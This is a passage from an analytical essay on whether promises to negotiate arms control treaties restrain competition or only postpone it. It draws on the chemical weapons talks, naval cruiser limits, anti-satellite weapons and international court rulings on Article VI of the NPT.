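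The attacks did spur the talks. Walker dates serious negotiation from April 1984, when Vice President Bush brought an American draft treaty to Geneva, one month after a UN report on the Iraqi attacks. That year the delegations agreed on the structure of a joint draft. They called it the "rolling text" because they updated it after every session, and they put disputed passages in brackets. UNIDIR credits the agreement on structure with helping to "lock in" what they had settled so far.

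The American draft called for inspections of government facilities at 48 hours' notice, with no right to refuse. The Soviet Union dismissed it immediately, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. Burck recounts in *Recent Progress Toward Chemical Disarmament* that some officials in Washington had championed such inspections, fully confident that Moscow would say no.

In August 1987 Moscow accepted the proposed inspections and made them central to its position, and American military and intelligence officials began an intense debate about them. Some backers of the proposal had not expected to honour it, but it became a serious commitment because it had not been withdrawn when Moscow changed its mind.

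Progress was somewhat faster after that. The two presidents signed a bilateral agreement in June 1990 to destroy chemical weapons and end their production. Australia presented a compromise text in March 1992, and the committee's German chairman, Adolf von Wagner, followed with a complete draft in June. The delegations agreed on a final version that August, which the Los Angeles Times' *After Decades, Accord Reached on Chemical Arms Draft Treaty* (1992) describes as nearly 200 pages long. In January 1993, 130 countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris.

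### How much Article IX caused

Even if the drafters of the BWC had left out Article IX, which promised further negotiations on chemical weapons, the talks would very probably have gone on in some form. The Geneva committee had already put chemical weapons on its agenda in August 1968, and Iraq would still have used gas. The General Assembly had taken up the subject in 1969, and in 1978 it called a chemical ban one of the most urgent tasks in disarmament.

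The BWC review conferences do not seem to have added much pressure either. The results the U.S. Department of State lists from the 1986 and 1991 conferences concern exchanges of biological data and ways to verify the biological ban. France gave way to objections in the negotiating committee, which met for about six months every year, rather than at a review conference.

UNIDIR calls the Soviet change of position "basically a result of internal changes in the States concerned", and it credits the improvement in East–West relations after the 1985 Geneva summit with much of the progress that followed. Supporters of the binary programme had another explanation. They had argued in 1985 that new American weapons would induce Moscow to accept inspection, and Moscow accepted it two years later, a few months before assembly began. The timing fits their explanation, but it fits Mikhail Gorbachev's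 coming to power just as well, and the Soviet government said in 1987 that the American programme would not affect its approach.

The end of the Cold War does not explain all of the Soviet concessions, however. In 1982 the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to regular on-site inspection of the destruction of stockpiles, and in February 1984 it agreed to the continuous presence of inspectors at destruction sites. Relations between the superpowers were very bad in both years. These concessions were smaller than the one in 1987, but the talks gave Moscow a forum for making them.

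Technical work also continued in years when political progress stalled. In 1983 the United States invited delegations to its test facility for destroying chemical weapons at Tooele, Utah. Diplomats from 30 countries came, but the Soviet Union and all its allies except Romania declined. Two years later Sweden proposed sorting chemicals into three categories according to the risk of their use in weapons, with different controls for each, and the negotiators kept to that approach in principle. From 1988 many governments ran trial inspections, the United States at a private chemical plant and the Soviet Union at a military site. Spain was still reporting on a trial in June 1992, in a paper listed by the Conference on Disarmament.

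All this suggests that the change in Moscow did most to make the treaty possible, and that the standing committee probably brought it about sooner and improved it. The contribution of Article IX is less clear. It helped make the biological ban acceptable in 1972, and it later gave governments a text to cite when they wanted the chemical talks to continue.

### The troop limits of 1992

The follow-on talks promised in the 1990 CFE Treaty took about 20 months, compared with 20 years for the chemical weapons talks. They began shortly after the treaty was signed, according to a White House statement in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1992). Unlike the chemical negotiators, these delegations had a deadline, the 1992 Helsinki meeting. Before that meeting opened in March, it was uncertain whether they would finish in time, according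 to an assessment on the Federation of American Scientists' website, but they signed an agreement at the Helsinki summit in July.

The agreement was modest. It is politically but not legally binding, according to the OSCE's *Concluding Act of the Negotiation on Personnel Strength of Conventional Armed Forces*, and its ceilings were to apply only 40 months after it entered into force. It left out sea-based naval forces, internal security forces and troops under UN command. Each state declared its own ceiling. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the American ceiling as 250,000 troops in the treaty area.

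A history of the treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists calls the limits "quite high". In the text held by the European history archive CVCE, the governments wrote that they had decided to limit their personnel "and, if applicable, reduce" it, so a state already below its ceiling did not have to reduce its personnel.

Even so, according to the Federation of American Scientists history, this was the first time in the twentieth century that European states had collectively agreed to limit their national forces. The agreement also let states monitor one another's figures, ask questions and censure any state that exceeded its ceiling. Wallner, however, judges in *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* that this agreement and others from the early 1990s were largely ineffective against the threats Europe faced by then, especially ethnic and religious conflicts.

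The case does show the value of having negotiators already in place. The Soviet Union broke up during the talks, and eight of its former republics had to take over its share of the main treaty. In June 1992 it became clear that Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan would not ratify that treaty before the Helsinki summit. Lynn Hansen, the American ambassador to the talks, proposed that all 29 states apply it provisionally. US government lawyers at first rejected the idea. Once Washington agreed, Hansen and the other delegates in Vienna persuaded the remaining governments in about ten days. The states also applied the troop agreement provisionally.

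### Kept when interests changed

Sceptics can accept most of this history and still deny that the promises had much effect. They argue that states kept both promises when their interests changed. The promise on chemical weapons was 15 years old when Moscow accepted inspection for reasons of its own. European governments agreed on troop ceilings after the confrontation that had led them to keep large armies was over. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are "not especially valuable", and chemical weapons may have fitted that description by the late 1980s. Congress had already ordered the US Army in 1985 to destroy its older chemical stocks, with or without a treaty.

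For sceptics, the seabed treaty is close to a control case. The same Geneva committee drafted its promise and the one in Article IX within about a year of each other, and both committed the parties to continue negotiations in good faith. American interests on the seabed did not change, and no second agreement followed. If the wording or the forum had been decisive, the two promises should have had more similar results.

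Defenders reply that a change of interests does not by itself produce a treaty. When Moscow changed its mind about inspection, it could accept a specific proposal that was already on paper, and the experts had been working on definitions and procedures for years. Even with that start, the negotiators needed five more years. Defenders can also say that the seabed comparison is not quite fair. The parties to the seabed treaty met for a review about every six years, while chemical weapons had a working group of their own from 1980. (A sceptic would answer that governments set up the group because they cared about the subject.)

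The reply is right about the forum, but the forum may have saved only a few years. Once the political conditions were right, the delegations to the CFE talks negotiated the main treaty, a long and technical document, in about 20 months. A chemical ban was harder because it had to cover the civilian chemical industry and satisfy 40 governments under a consensus rule. If those governments had started from nothing in 1987, they might not have finished until the later 1990s.

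A delay of that length could have put US ratification at risk. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 after a long and contentious debate, four days before the treaty entered into force, and nobody can know whether the Senate would have approved it several years later.

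## The view that such promises only postpone it

Critics of promises to negotiate think the long wait for the chemical weapons ban, during which the United States resumed production, was typical. They think a promise lets governments sign an agreement and keep building weapons. Others agree that promises mostly postpone the question but support the delay, because they think governments should not write rules for a weapon before they understand it.

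### Negotiating without wanting an agreement

Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, defined negotiation in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964) as a process in which parties make proposals "ostensibly" to reach an agreement. He chose that word deliberately, because governments also negotiate for what he called side effects, such as collecting intelligence, making propaganda, impressing third parties or gaining time until they are stronger. None of these requires an agreement, and an early one would end some of them. A paper from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, likewise notes that talks can show the public a government's interest in peace even when nobody expects a result.

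According to Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s, cared more about winning the propaganda battle in arms talks than about reaching agreements. In 1955 he supported "Open Skies", a proposal to let the two superpowers photograph each other's territory from the air, mainly as a way to deflect pressure from allies and the public while the United States pursued an arms race in which it was doing well. In a memo that June he predicted that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely, and wrote that America's military potential gave it bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished".

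No treaty had obliged Dulles to hold talks, so his case shows only that talks can serve as cover. A standing promise makes that cover easier to arrange because the meetings are already scheduled. It can also make the talks awkward to abandon, as American officials found after pledging in 1963 to keep negotiating a complete nuclear test ban.

Other critics worry that only one side will stop building. The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) argues that Americans expect other parties to keep agreements "righteously", and that this has disadvantaged the United States for a century. If that is right, a promise could restrain the more trusting government while giving its rival time to build. The seabed talks do not fit this description, because American officials entered them knowing exactly which equipment they meant to keep.

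### Keeping a promise that costs nothing

States keep most of the agreements they sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that this is less encouraging than it sounds, because most treaties require states to change their plans only slightly. They compare this record to that of a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. They call the size of the change a treaty requires its "depth". A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because a state would gain almost nothing by cheating.

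One worked example uses tariffs. Two countries charge each other 100% unless they agree on something lower, and each can punish cheating by suspending the deal. A threat to suspend it for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Even a threat to end the deal forever cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. The numbers depend on the assumptions, including an interest rate of 5% per period, but the same reasoning applies to weapons whenever each side would like to cheat while the other complies.

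A bare promise to negotiate is about as shallow as a commitment can be. A government that sends a delegation to Geneva every year has kept it, or at least nobody can easily prove otherwise. The argument also helps explain why the second agreement is so difficult. If negotiators start with weapons that nobody badly wants, as they did on the seabed, the weapons they leave for later are the ones somebody would gain by keeping. The later treaty therefore needs to be deeper than the first and to have stronger enforcement, which the promise does not provide.

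The American-Soviet missile talks fit this account well, because the two sides kept their promise to negotiate but produced a treaty that mostly accommodated their programmes. The 1972 SALT agreement promised a second round of talks, which led to SALT II in 1979. SALT II required real cuts in launchers and bombers. But as Downs and colleagues point out, it also let the number of land-based missiles with several warheads grow by 40% by 1985, and it allowed enough cruise missiles on bombers that total nuclear weapons could rise by 50–70%. They quote the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who saw a "remarkable compatibility" between these limits and what both sides already planned to build.

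The treaties of 1987–91 on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms are exceptions. They cut much deeper, without any provision for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues concede that these treaties are not easy to explain, but suggest that they look deep only when compared with the plans of a Soviet system that was disappearing. That is plausible, but it makes their argument harder to test, because one can use political change to explain away almost any deep treaty.

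### Holding out for better terms

Fearon doubts that weak enforcement is usually the main obstacle. If it were, he argues, leaders would be unhappy about the deals they were missing and would look for better ways to enforce them, and Downs and colleagues do not show that American and Soviet leaders felt that way. In his model, governments first have to settle on one of many possible agreements, though each prefers different terms, and then have to enforce it.

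Fearon finds that states have more trouble agreeing on terms when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. He accepts political scientists' older view that this expectation makes cooperation easier, but only for enforcement, where each state can punish the other's cheating later. Suppose that better terms are worth 10 a year to a government and that it loses 50 for each year without a deal. If the deal will last two years, better terms are worth only 20 in total, so the government should settle at once. If the deal will last 30 years, they are worth 300, and holding out for several years makes sense as long as the other side might give way. The other side can make the same calculation, so both may hold out for years and lose a great deal, even though both would prefer almost any of the deals on offer to none.

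The first SALT talks are one of his examples. By then each superpower could count the other's missile launchers with satellites, so checking compliance was no longer the main difficulty. The two sides spent most of their effort on how many missile defences each could have and where, which missiles to count, and what levels to allow.

Fearon's argument complicates the view that promises restrain competition. Supporters of that view value a standing committee because it keeps a subject under discussion when political conditions are bad, but on his account, a delegation that knows the committee will meet again next year has less reason to concede anything this year. His model does not measure the size of this effect, and the chemical weapons committee did eventually produce a treaty. But his account does imply that long delays are weak evidence of bad faith, because governments that sincerely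 want a deal can also take decades to reach one.

### Weapons built to be traded away

The prospect of further talks can also give a government a reason to build bargaining chips, which are weapons it develops or keeps at least partly to trade for concessions.

Bargaining chips are sometimes traded. In 1970 Nixon administration officials defended Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles, partly by arguing that cancelling it would waste leverage in the SALT talks. Two years later the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses that negotiation to show that governments pursue disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time. Some of Safeguard's supporters wanted the system for its own sake, so it was only partly a bargaining chip.

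The United States deployed a long-range cruise missile that it had kept in development partly as a bargaining chip. The SALT agreement of May 1972 did not mention cruise missiles, and within weeks the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked Congress for money to develop one that submarines could launch. In 1973 Henry Kissinger urged the Pentagon to continue the programme, partly to have something to trade in the next round of talks. But once the missile began to look cheap and accurate, the military no longer wanted to trade it, and disagreement over cruise missiles helped to delay SALT II. The treaty signed in 1979 allowed them on bombers. The air force had its version in service by the end of 1982, and the navy's Tomahawk followed soon after.

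The armed forces might have developed a cruise missile anyway, since better engines and guidance were making one practical. But the promised talks helped protect the programme early on, when it had few supporters, and by the time it was useful as a bargaining chip, it had gained more.

### The cruiser race after 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a clear example of competition shifting to weapons that a treaty leaves less restricted. It capped the total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers, but for cruisers it limited only the size of each ship (10,000 tons) and the calibre of its guns (8 inches). Few existing cruisers came close to 10,000 tons, but the limit was set that high largely because Britain had recently built some that did and did not want to scrap them.

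Navies soon treated the maximum as the standard. In 1924 and 1925, Britain and Australia began seven cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and Japan began four. Congress authorised eight for the US Navy in December 1924. A new cruiser smaller than those of rival navies would have been a poor investment, so each programme made the next one more likely.

President Calvin Coolidge called a conference in Geneva in 1927 to extend the limits to cruisers. France and Italy declined to take part, and Britain and the United States could not agree on what to count. Britain had long trade routes to protect and wanted 70 cruisers, most of them fairly small. The United States had few overseas bases, so it wanted large ships with a long range and 8-inch guns. It also wanted a limit on total tonnage that was too low for 70 British cruisers. The conference broke up in August after six weeks, and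 in February 1929 Congress authorised another 15 large cruisers.

Britain, Japan and the United States finally agreed on limits in London in April 1930. They divided cruisers into heavy ones, with guns larger than 6.1 inches, and light ones.

| Navy | Heavy cruisers allowed | Heavy cruiser tonnage | Light cruiser tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 180,000 | 143,500 |
| Britain and dominions | 15 | 146,800 | 192,200 |
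| Japan | 12 | 108,400 | 100,450 |

The limits of 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan matched the number of 8-inch cruisers each already had in service or under construction, so neither had to scrap any. The United States gave up more on paper, since Congress had authorised 23, but it had not yet begun most of them. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the heavy cruiser limits were fairly shallow, because they stopped the race roughly where it already stood.

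Japan then designed cruisers to get around the new limit. In 1931 it began the first of four "light" cruisers that carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns but had hulls large enough for 8-inch guns, which it fitted after leaving the treaty system. The United States and Britain responded by building large light cruisers of their own.

The Washington treaty also had more trouble with cheating than most. Downs and colleagues call it the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. Japan's *Atago*, one of the new heavy cruisers, exceeded its announced size by 20%, and so did an Italian cruiser. Two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. This supports their view that treaties that demand real sacrifices also create real temptations. (They also cite the giant Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which is a less convincing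 example because Japan began building it after the limits had expired.)

Critics can fairly say that the powers put off limiting cruisers and then raced to build them. But the treaty's promised review conference did not commit anyone to limit cruisers, so the case is better evidence about the effects of partial limits than about promises to negotiate the rest later.

The prospect of talks had some effect at the end. In July 1929, as Britain and the United States prepared for the London conference, Britain suspended work on two heavy cruisers and President Herbert Hoover delayed three. Britain cancelled its two the following January. This was restraint in the sense used here, but it was small in scale and came only once both governments wanted a deal.

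The cruiser race was also cheaper than the battleship race it replaced, since a heavy cruiser cost only a fraction as much as a battleship. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) identifies a desire to avoid a costly naval arms race as a primary motive for the 1922 treaty. Navies would have needed some new cruisers anyway, and the three powers probably spent less on warships in the 1920s than they would have without the treaty.

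### Weapons in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It does not ban conventional weapons there or missiles that attack satellites from the ground, and it contains no promise to negotiate about them. The UN General Assembly made that promise in June 1978, at a special session on disarmament. The session's final document called for further measures and "appropriate international negotiations" to prevent an arms race in outer space. This commitment was political, and it did not set a deadline, name a forum or impose a freeze.

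Both superpowers already had anti-satellite programmes. Since 1968, the Soviet Union had been testing a spacecraft that approached its target and exploded. The two governments held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, but the talks ended as relations deteriorated. The Soviet Union proposed treaties in 1981 and 1983. From 1985 to 1994, the Conference on Disarmament had a committee on space, but its members never agreed to let it negotiate.

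States have destroyed their own satellites with missiles five times since the special session: the United States in 1985 and 2008, China in 2007, India in 2019 and Russia in 2021. The Chinese test alone left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. In 2008 the United States used a modified missile defence interceptor, which shows how hard it is to say which weapons a space treaty should cover.

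The main proposals have tended to protect whatever their sponsors value. In 2008 Russia and China proposed a ban on placing weapons in space. It would have stopped orbiting missile defences, which worried both countries, but left them free to develop and test ground-based missiles. The United States objected to that gap and to the lack of verification. In April 2022 it promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. In December the General Assembly endorsed the idea, though Russia and China voted against it. The American pledge does not restrict missile defence interceptors. This pattern roughly fits Fearon's model, in which several agreements are possible and each side holds out for the one that limits the other more.

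As of 2026, a General Assembly working group with a mandate until 2028 is considering the subject. The group works by consensus and can recommend measures. Governments still have not begun negotiating the treaty that the special session had in mind, so the 1978 promise has postponed the question for 48 years.

There were nevertheless fewer tests than one would expect from unchecked competition. Lamberth and Scharre classify the superpowers' restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War as a tacit understanding. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests in 1983, and Congress blocked further American tests against satellites in late 1985. Both countries depended on satellites and had reason to fear retaliation against their own. This restraint owed little to the 1978 document, but it does mean that failed talks need not lead to a full-scale arms race.

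### The case for waiting

Defenders of delay can point to early rules that failed because their drafters guessed wrong about the technology. Before the First World War, states banned only poison gas released by projectiles, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 was technically allowed, as Lamberth and Scharre note. In 1907 states banned the bombardment of "undefended" cities without foreseeing how little air defences would do against bombers. Other rules required submarines to surface and take a merchant ship's crew on board before sinking it. Germany at first tried to comply, but surfaced submarines were vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships.

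An early ban can also be too strict. In 1899, states banned expanding bullets in war, but police forces now use them widely because they are less likely to pass through one person and hit another. When a ban prevents something useful, the loss is harder to notice because nobody sees what was prevented.

Verification may also become easier with time. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors because it expected them to spy, so a treaty limiting missile numbers in 1955 would have had to rely on trust. Satellites largely removed that obstacle in the 1960s, and Fearon credits them with making serious talks on missile limits possible.

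On this view, a promise to negotiate is a reasonable way to handle ignorance. Governments record that the question is open, watch how the technology develops and write the rule when they know what it should cover. The United States and Russia have argued that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be premature. Even Lamberth and Scharre, who favour preparing for limits on military AI, describe a real verification problem. A smart weapon can look just like a dumb one, and a government could change the software after inspectors leave.

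These examples are good evidence against writing detailed technical rules too early, but weaker evidence for waiting. In the gas and submarine cases, states had no working procedure for revising the rules as the technology changed, and a treaty with regular revisions might have done better than a fixed rule or none. Some of the failures also had little to do with ignorance. Germany was looking for a weapon that would break the stalemate on the Western Front, and a better definition of gas weapons might not have stopped it from using gas.

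### Deployed weapons acquire defenders

Waiting keeps a government's options open only if they do not get worse in the meantime. Once a weapon is in service, officers plan around it, companies and their workers depend on the contracts, and other countries buy their own, which gives all of them reasons to oppose a ban. Scharre and Lamberth think it may be easier to ban weapons that armed forces do not yet rely on for defence, and they cite the legal scholar Sean Watts's finding that weapons states have integrated into their military operations tend to be hard to regulate.

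The Hague conferences are a small but fairly clear example. In 1899 the delegates banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, partly because an American officer, William Crozier, argued that better aircraft might one day shorten wars. The great powers could accept this easily because nobody had an aircraft that was much use for bombing. When the second conference renewed the ban in 1907, airships were becoming practical, and three of the most important governments, France, Germany and Russia, no longer wanted the ban and did not sign.

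The cruise missile followed a similar path in the 1970s, and by 1930 the cruisers were too numerous for anyone to propose abolishing them. States can still give up weapons after deploying them, however. They later banned anti-personnel landmines and chemical weapons, which armies had stockpiled in enormous numbers, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles removed weapons that both superpowers had only recently deployed. In those cases governments had come to think that the weapons' military or political drawbacks outweighed their value. A government that waits is betting that states will reach the same conclusion about the weapon under discussion.

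Promising to negotiate later makes more sense for some weapons than others. A five-year delay does little harm when a weapon is years away and nobody is spending much on it, and negotiators may learn a good deal in that time. But if several states are already buying the weapon, the delay mostly benefits the people who want to keep it.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers avoided some of this dilemma. States adopted it before such weapons were in wide use, and they did not have to predict the technology because they banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power. The ban has held so far. It may have been an easy case, because the banned purpose was narrow and armies could keep their other lasers. Military AI has no single, narrow purpose. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity and say that many armed forces already expect it to change how they fight.

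## Whether a promise to negotiate can be enforced

If waiting mostly helps the states that already have a weapon, the other parties to a treaty need a way to make the promised talks happen. They can sue or drop obligations of their own in response, and states have tried both. The leading early case on promises to negotiate concerned a disused railway.

### What a duty to negotiate requires

Before the First World War, the railway from Vilna (now Vilnius) to the Baltic port of Libau passed through Landwarów and Kaisiadorys. The war destroyed the stretch between those two towns. A Polish general occupied Vilna in 1920, and Lithuania, which claimed the city, refused to reopen its part of the line until the dispute over Vilna was settled. In December 1927 the Council of the League of Nations recommended that Poland and Lithuania begin direct negotiations to establish good relations, and both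 accepted. They met in Königsberg in 1928 but failed to agree on the railway.

Poland argued that by accepting the recommendation, Lithuania had agreed to reach an agreement as well as to negotiate, and therefore had to open the railway line. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected this argument in *Railway Traffic between Lithuania and Poland* (1931). It held that the two governments had to enter negotiations and "pursue them as far as possible", but that "an obligation to negotiate does not imply an obligation to reach an agreement". The Spectator's *Equal Justice* (1931) pointed out that the decision was unanimous, so even the Polish judge voted against Poland's case.

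Lithuania had told the court openly that it would keep the line closed. The judges did not rule on whether a government could say that and still be negotiating in good faith, because nobody had asked them to.

The International Court of Justice, which replaced the Permanent Court in 1946, came closer to that question in 1969. West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands over how to divide the bed of the North Sea. Its neighbours wanted boundaries at an equal distance from each coast, which would have left West Germany a small area because its coast curves inwards. By 11 votes to 6, the Court held that no rule required this method and that the three governments had to negotiate boundaries on fair principles. According to Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*, the talks had to be "meaningful" and not just a formal process. They would not be meaningful if one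 party insisted on its own position "without contemplating any modification of it".

The three governments signed boundary treaties in January 1971. Before the case began, they had promised to settle the boundaries on whatever principles the Court gave them. All three also stood to gain from clear boundaries, since companies are reluctant to drill in disputed areas. Few arms control talks start from such favourable conditions.

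Other tribunals have specified further what a duty to negotiate requires, and *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI of the Treaty* (Roscini, 2015) collects the main rulings. In 1957, arbitrators in a dispute between France and Spain over Lake Lanoux listed conduct that would breach the duty, including breaking off talks without justification, abnormal delays, and systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests. In a 1972 case between Greece and West Germany, a tribunal held that the parties had to make serious efforts to compromise, even if that meant giving up strongly held positions.

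So a promise to negotiate has legal content. Under the 1969 test, a delegation that attended every session would still be in breach if it had orders never to change its position on the main point. This may describe the American position on submarine-detection equipment after the seabed treaty.

A breach of a promise to negotiate is hard to prove, partly because courts presume a state is acting in good faith until someone shows otherwise. In 2011 the International Court of Justice found that Greece had not proved its claim that Macedonia failed to negotiate in good faith over Macedonia's name. The Court added that nobody can measure good faith by the result of the talks. Delegations also rarely publish their instructions, and one that makes small concessions on secondary points can look flexible for a long time.

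### The Court's reading of Article VI

In 1996 the same court gave a much stricter interpretation of Article VI of the NPT, the most important promise to negotiate in arms control. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges could not reach a definite answer for the extreme case in which a state's survival is at stake. They then addressed Article VI, which the Assembly had not asked about.

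Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on three subjects: effective measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", effective measures towards nuclear disarmament, and a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The words "at an early date" apply only to the arms race and set no deadline for ending it.

The International Court of Justice (1996) held that parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to do more than negotiate. They had "an obligation to achieve a precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, and a "twofold obligation to pursue and to conclude negotiations". All 14 judges, including those from nuclear-armed states, voted for the court's formal statement that states must "bring to a conclusion" talks leading to disarmament. That December the General Assembly underlined this conclusion in a resolution, passed by 115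 votes to 22 with 32 abstentions. But the court's opinion was advisory and did not bind any government.

A duty to conclude disarmament negotiations is hard to reconcile with the text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Roscini points out that Article VI mentions pursuing negotiations but never concluding them, and that no state can conclude a disarmament treaty alone. The drafters did write a stronger duty into Article III, which requires non-nuclear states to negotiate and conclude agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that they are not building weapons. The drafting history also weighs against a duty to conclude. The two superpowers resisted any disarmament commitment, and Roscini quotes Mohamed Shaker, a historian of the negotiations, who wrote that several states accepted the duty to negotiate only "lukewarmly", because the superpowers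 would accept nothing else.

There is also a procedural objection. According to *The Meaning of Article VI of the Treaty*, Christopher Ford, an American nonproliferation official, suggested in 2007 that the Court had exceeded its powers by interpreting an article nobody had asked it about.

The case for the Court's reading relies on the treaty's purpose. The NPT was a bargain in which most states gave up nuclear weapons for good and received access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. If the nuclear powers could keep that promise by negotiating forever, the other parties would have received much less than they gave. *The Meaning of Article VI of the Treaty* argues that the treaty's object and purpose should count heavily in interpreting Article VI. Burroughs reports in *Good Faith* that Marcelo Kohen, a Geneva law professor, has defended the duty to conclude negotiations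 on similar grounds. Kohen accepts that Article VI does not contain the word "conclude" but thinks the treaty's purpose implies it.

The textual argument seems stronger, because a court that reads a result into a promise to negotiate gives one side something it asked for and did not get. But the two readings differ less in practice than they appear to. Around 190 states are parties to the NPT, and a failure to agree on disarmament does not by itself show which of them is responsible. Under either reading, a judge would have to examine how each state behaved.

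The Court's reading would matter most after a long period without results. If states owe only good conduct, they could negotiate sincerely for a century without breaching their obligation, but if they also owe a result, their explanations for not reaching one become harder to believe with each decade.

Roscini rejects the duty to conclude but applies a similar test to partial agreements. The nuclear powers argue that treaties reducing or capping their arsenals help fulfil Article VI. Another legal scholar, Daniel Joyner, answers that the article requires disarmament, so a treaty that leaves the arsenals in place does not count. Roscini thinks that such treaties count if they are a first step in a sincere process towards disarmament, but not if the nuclear powers use them to put disarmament off indefinitely. His test turns the distinction between restraint and postponement into a legal rule,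 but it is very hard to apply because the same treaty can be a first step or a delaying tactic depending on what its signatories do next.

### Bedjaoui's account of good faith

Mohammed Bedjaoui, an Algerian judge who was president of the Court in 1996, later said at a conference in Geneva that good faith requires states to keep the talks going, persevere in looking for a compromise, be willing to change their positions and share information. They may not deceive each other or end the talks without justification. According to Burroughs, who ran an American lawyers' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons and spoke at the same event, much of Bedjaoui's list repeated the earlier case law.

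Bedjaoui went further, saying that states may not choose which parts of the NPT to carry out and that they must avoid any initiative that would make the promised disarmament treaty impossible. If a court accepted the second point, even a bare promise to negotiate would contain something like an interim limit, because a government could break it by building a weapon that would make the treaty impossible during the talks.

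It is not clear which weapons that would cover. Jacqueline Cabasso, another campaigner at the conference, described American, British and French policy as "fewer but newer", meaning that these states cut their arsenals while improving the weapons they keep. A new generation of missiles may make disarmament less likely, but it does not make a treaty impossible, and states have signed treaties to scrap nearly new weapons. Bedjaoui was also giving his own view, and a judge with a narrower one could accept all the earlier case law and still find modernisation legal.

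### The Marshall Islands cases

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, tried to obtain a binding judgment based on the 1996 opinion. On 24 April 2014 it filed applications against all nine states with nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. It accused them of failing to pursue negotiations on disarmament and on ending the arms race.

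The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted it in advance. The other six nuclear-armed states would have had to agree to the Marshall Islands' cases against them, and none did. The Marshall Islands also sued the United States in federal court, but an appeals court ended that case in 2017, partly because it held that private parties and foreign states could not enforce Article VI in American courts.

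On 5 October 2016 the International Court dismissed the three remaining cases without deciding what Article VI requires. It found that when the Marshall Islands filed its applications, it had no legal dispute with the states it was suing.

| Case | Vote that there was no dispute |
|---|---|
| India | 9 to 7 |
| Pakistan | 9 to 7 |
| Britain | 8 to 8, decided by the president's casting vote |

The majority's reasoning depended on what each respondent knew. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) in the Pakistan case, a dispute exists if the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the applicant positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands relied on two earlier statements. In September 2013 its foreign minister urged all nuclear states to "intensify efforts" on disarmament, which the Court treated as encouragement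 rather than an accusation. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, its representative said that nuclear-armed states were "failing to fulfil their legal obligations". The Court thought this came closer to showing a dispute but was still too general, because it did not mention Pakistan or explain what Pakistan had done wrong.

The dissenters replied that the Court had invented a requirement. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* argued that the Court's earlier case law had never required a state to give notice of a claim, and that judges could infer a dispute from how the two sides behaved. He thought their conduct was enough to show a dispute, since India had voted for disarmament resolutions while keeping its arsenal and the Marshall Islands had publicly objected to that sort of conduct.

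Vice-President Abdulqawi Yusuf also rejected the awareness test, although he agreed with the result for Pakistan. He noted that Pakistan had consistently voted for resolutions to negotiate a disarmament treaty, so it and the Marshall Islands had not actually disagreed. Britain had opposed such resolutions, and Yusuf voted with the dissenters in its case, which tied the vote. Oddly, under his approach a government could protect itself from a lawsuit by voting for talks every year while continuing to build warheads, because its stated position would match the applicant's.

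*Decision of the International Court of Justice in the Nuclear Arms Race* (de Souza Schmitz, 2016) reports Judge Peter Tomka's observation that the World Court had never before, in nearly a century, dismissed a case between states for this reason. Tomka believed there was a dispute, but he still voted against going on to the merits because he thought the Court could not judge one nuclear state's conduct in negotiations without the others present. That objection is more serious than the awareness test, because it would have applied even if the Marshall Islands had first sent each government a formal complaint. Britain's best defence would have been that it could not negotiate disarmament by itself, and the Court could not have tested that defence without examining what the United States and Russia were willing to do.

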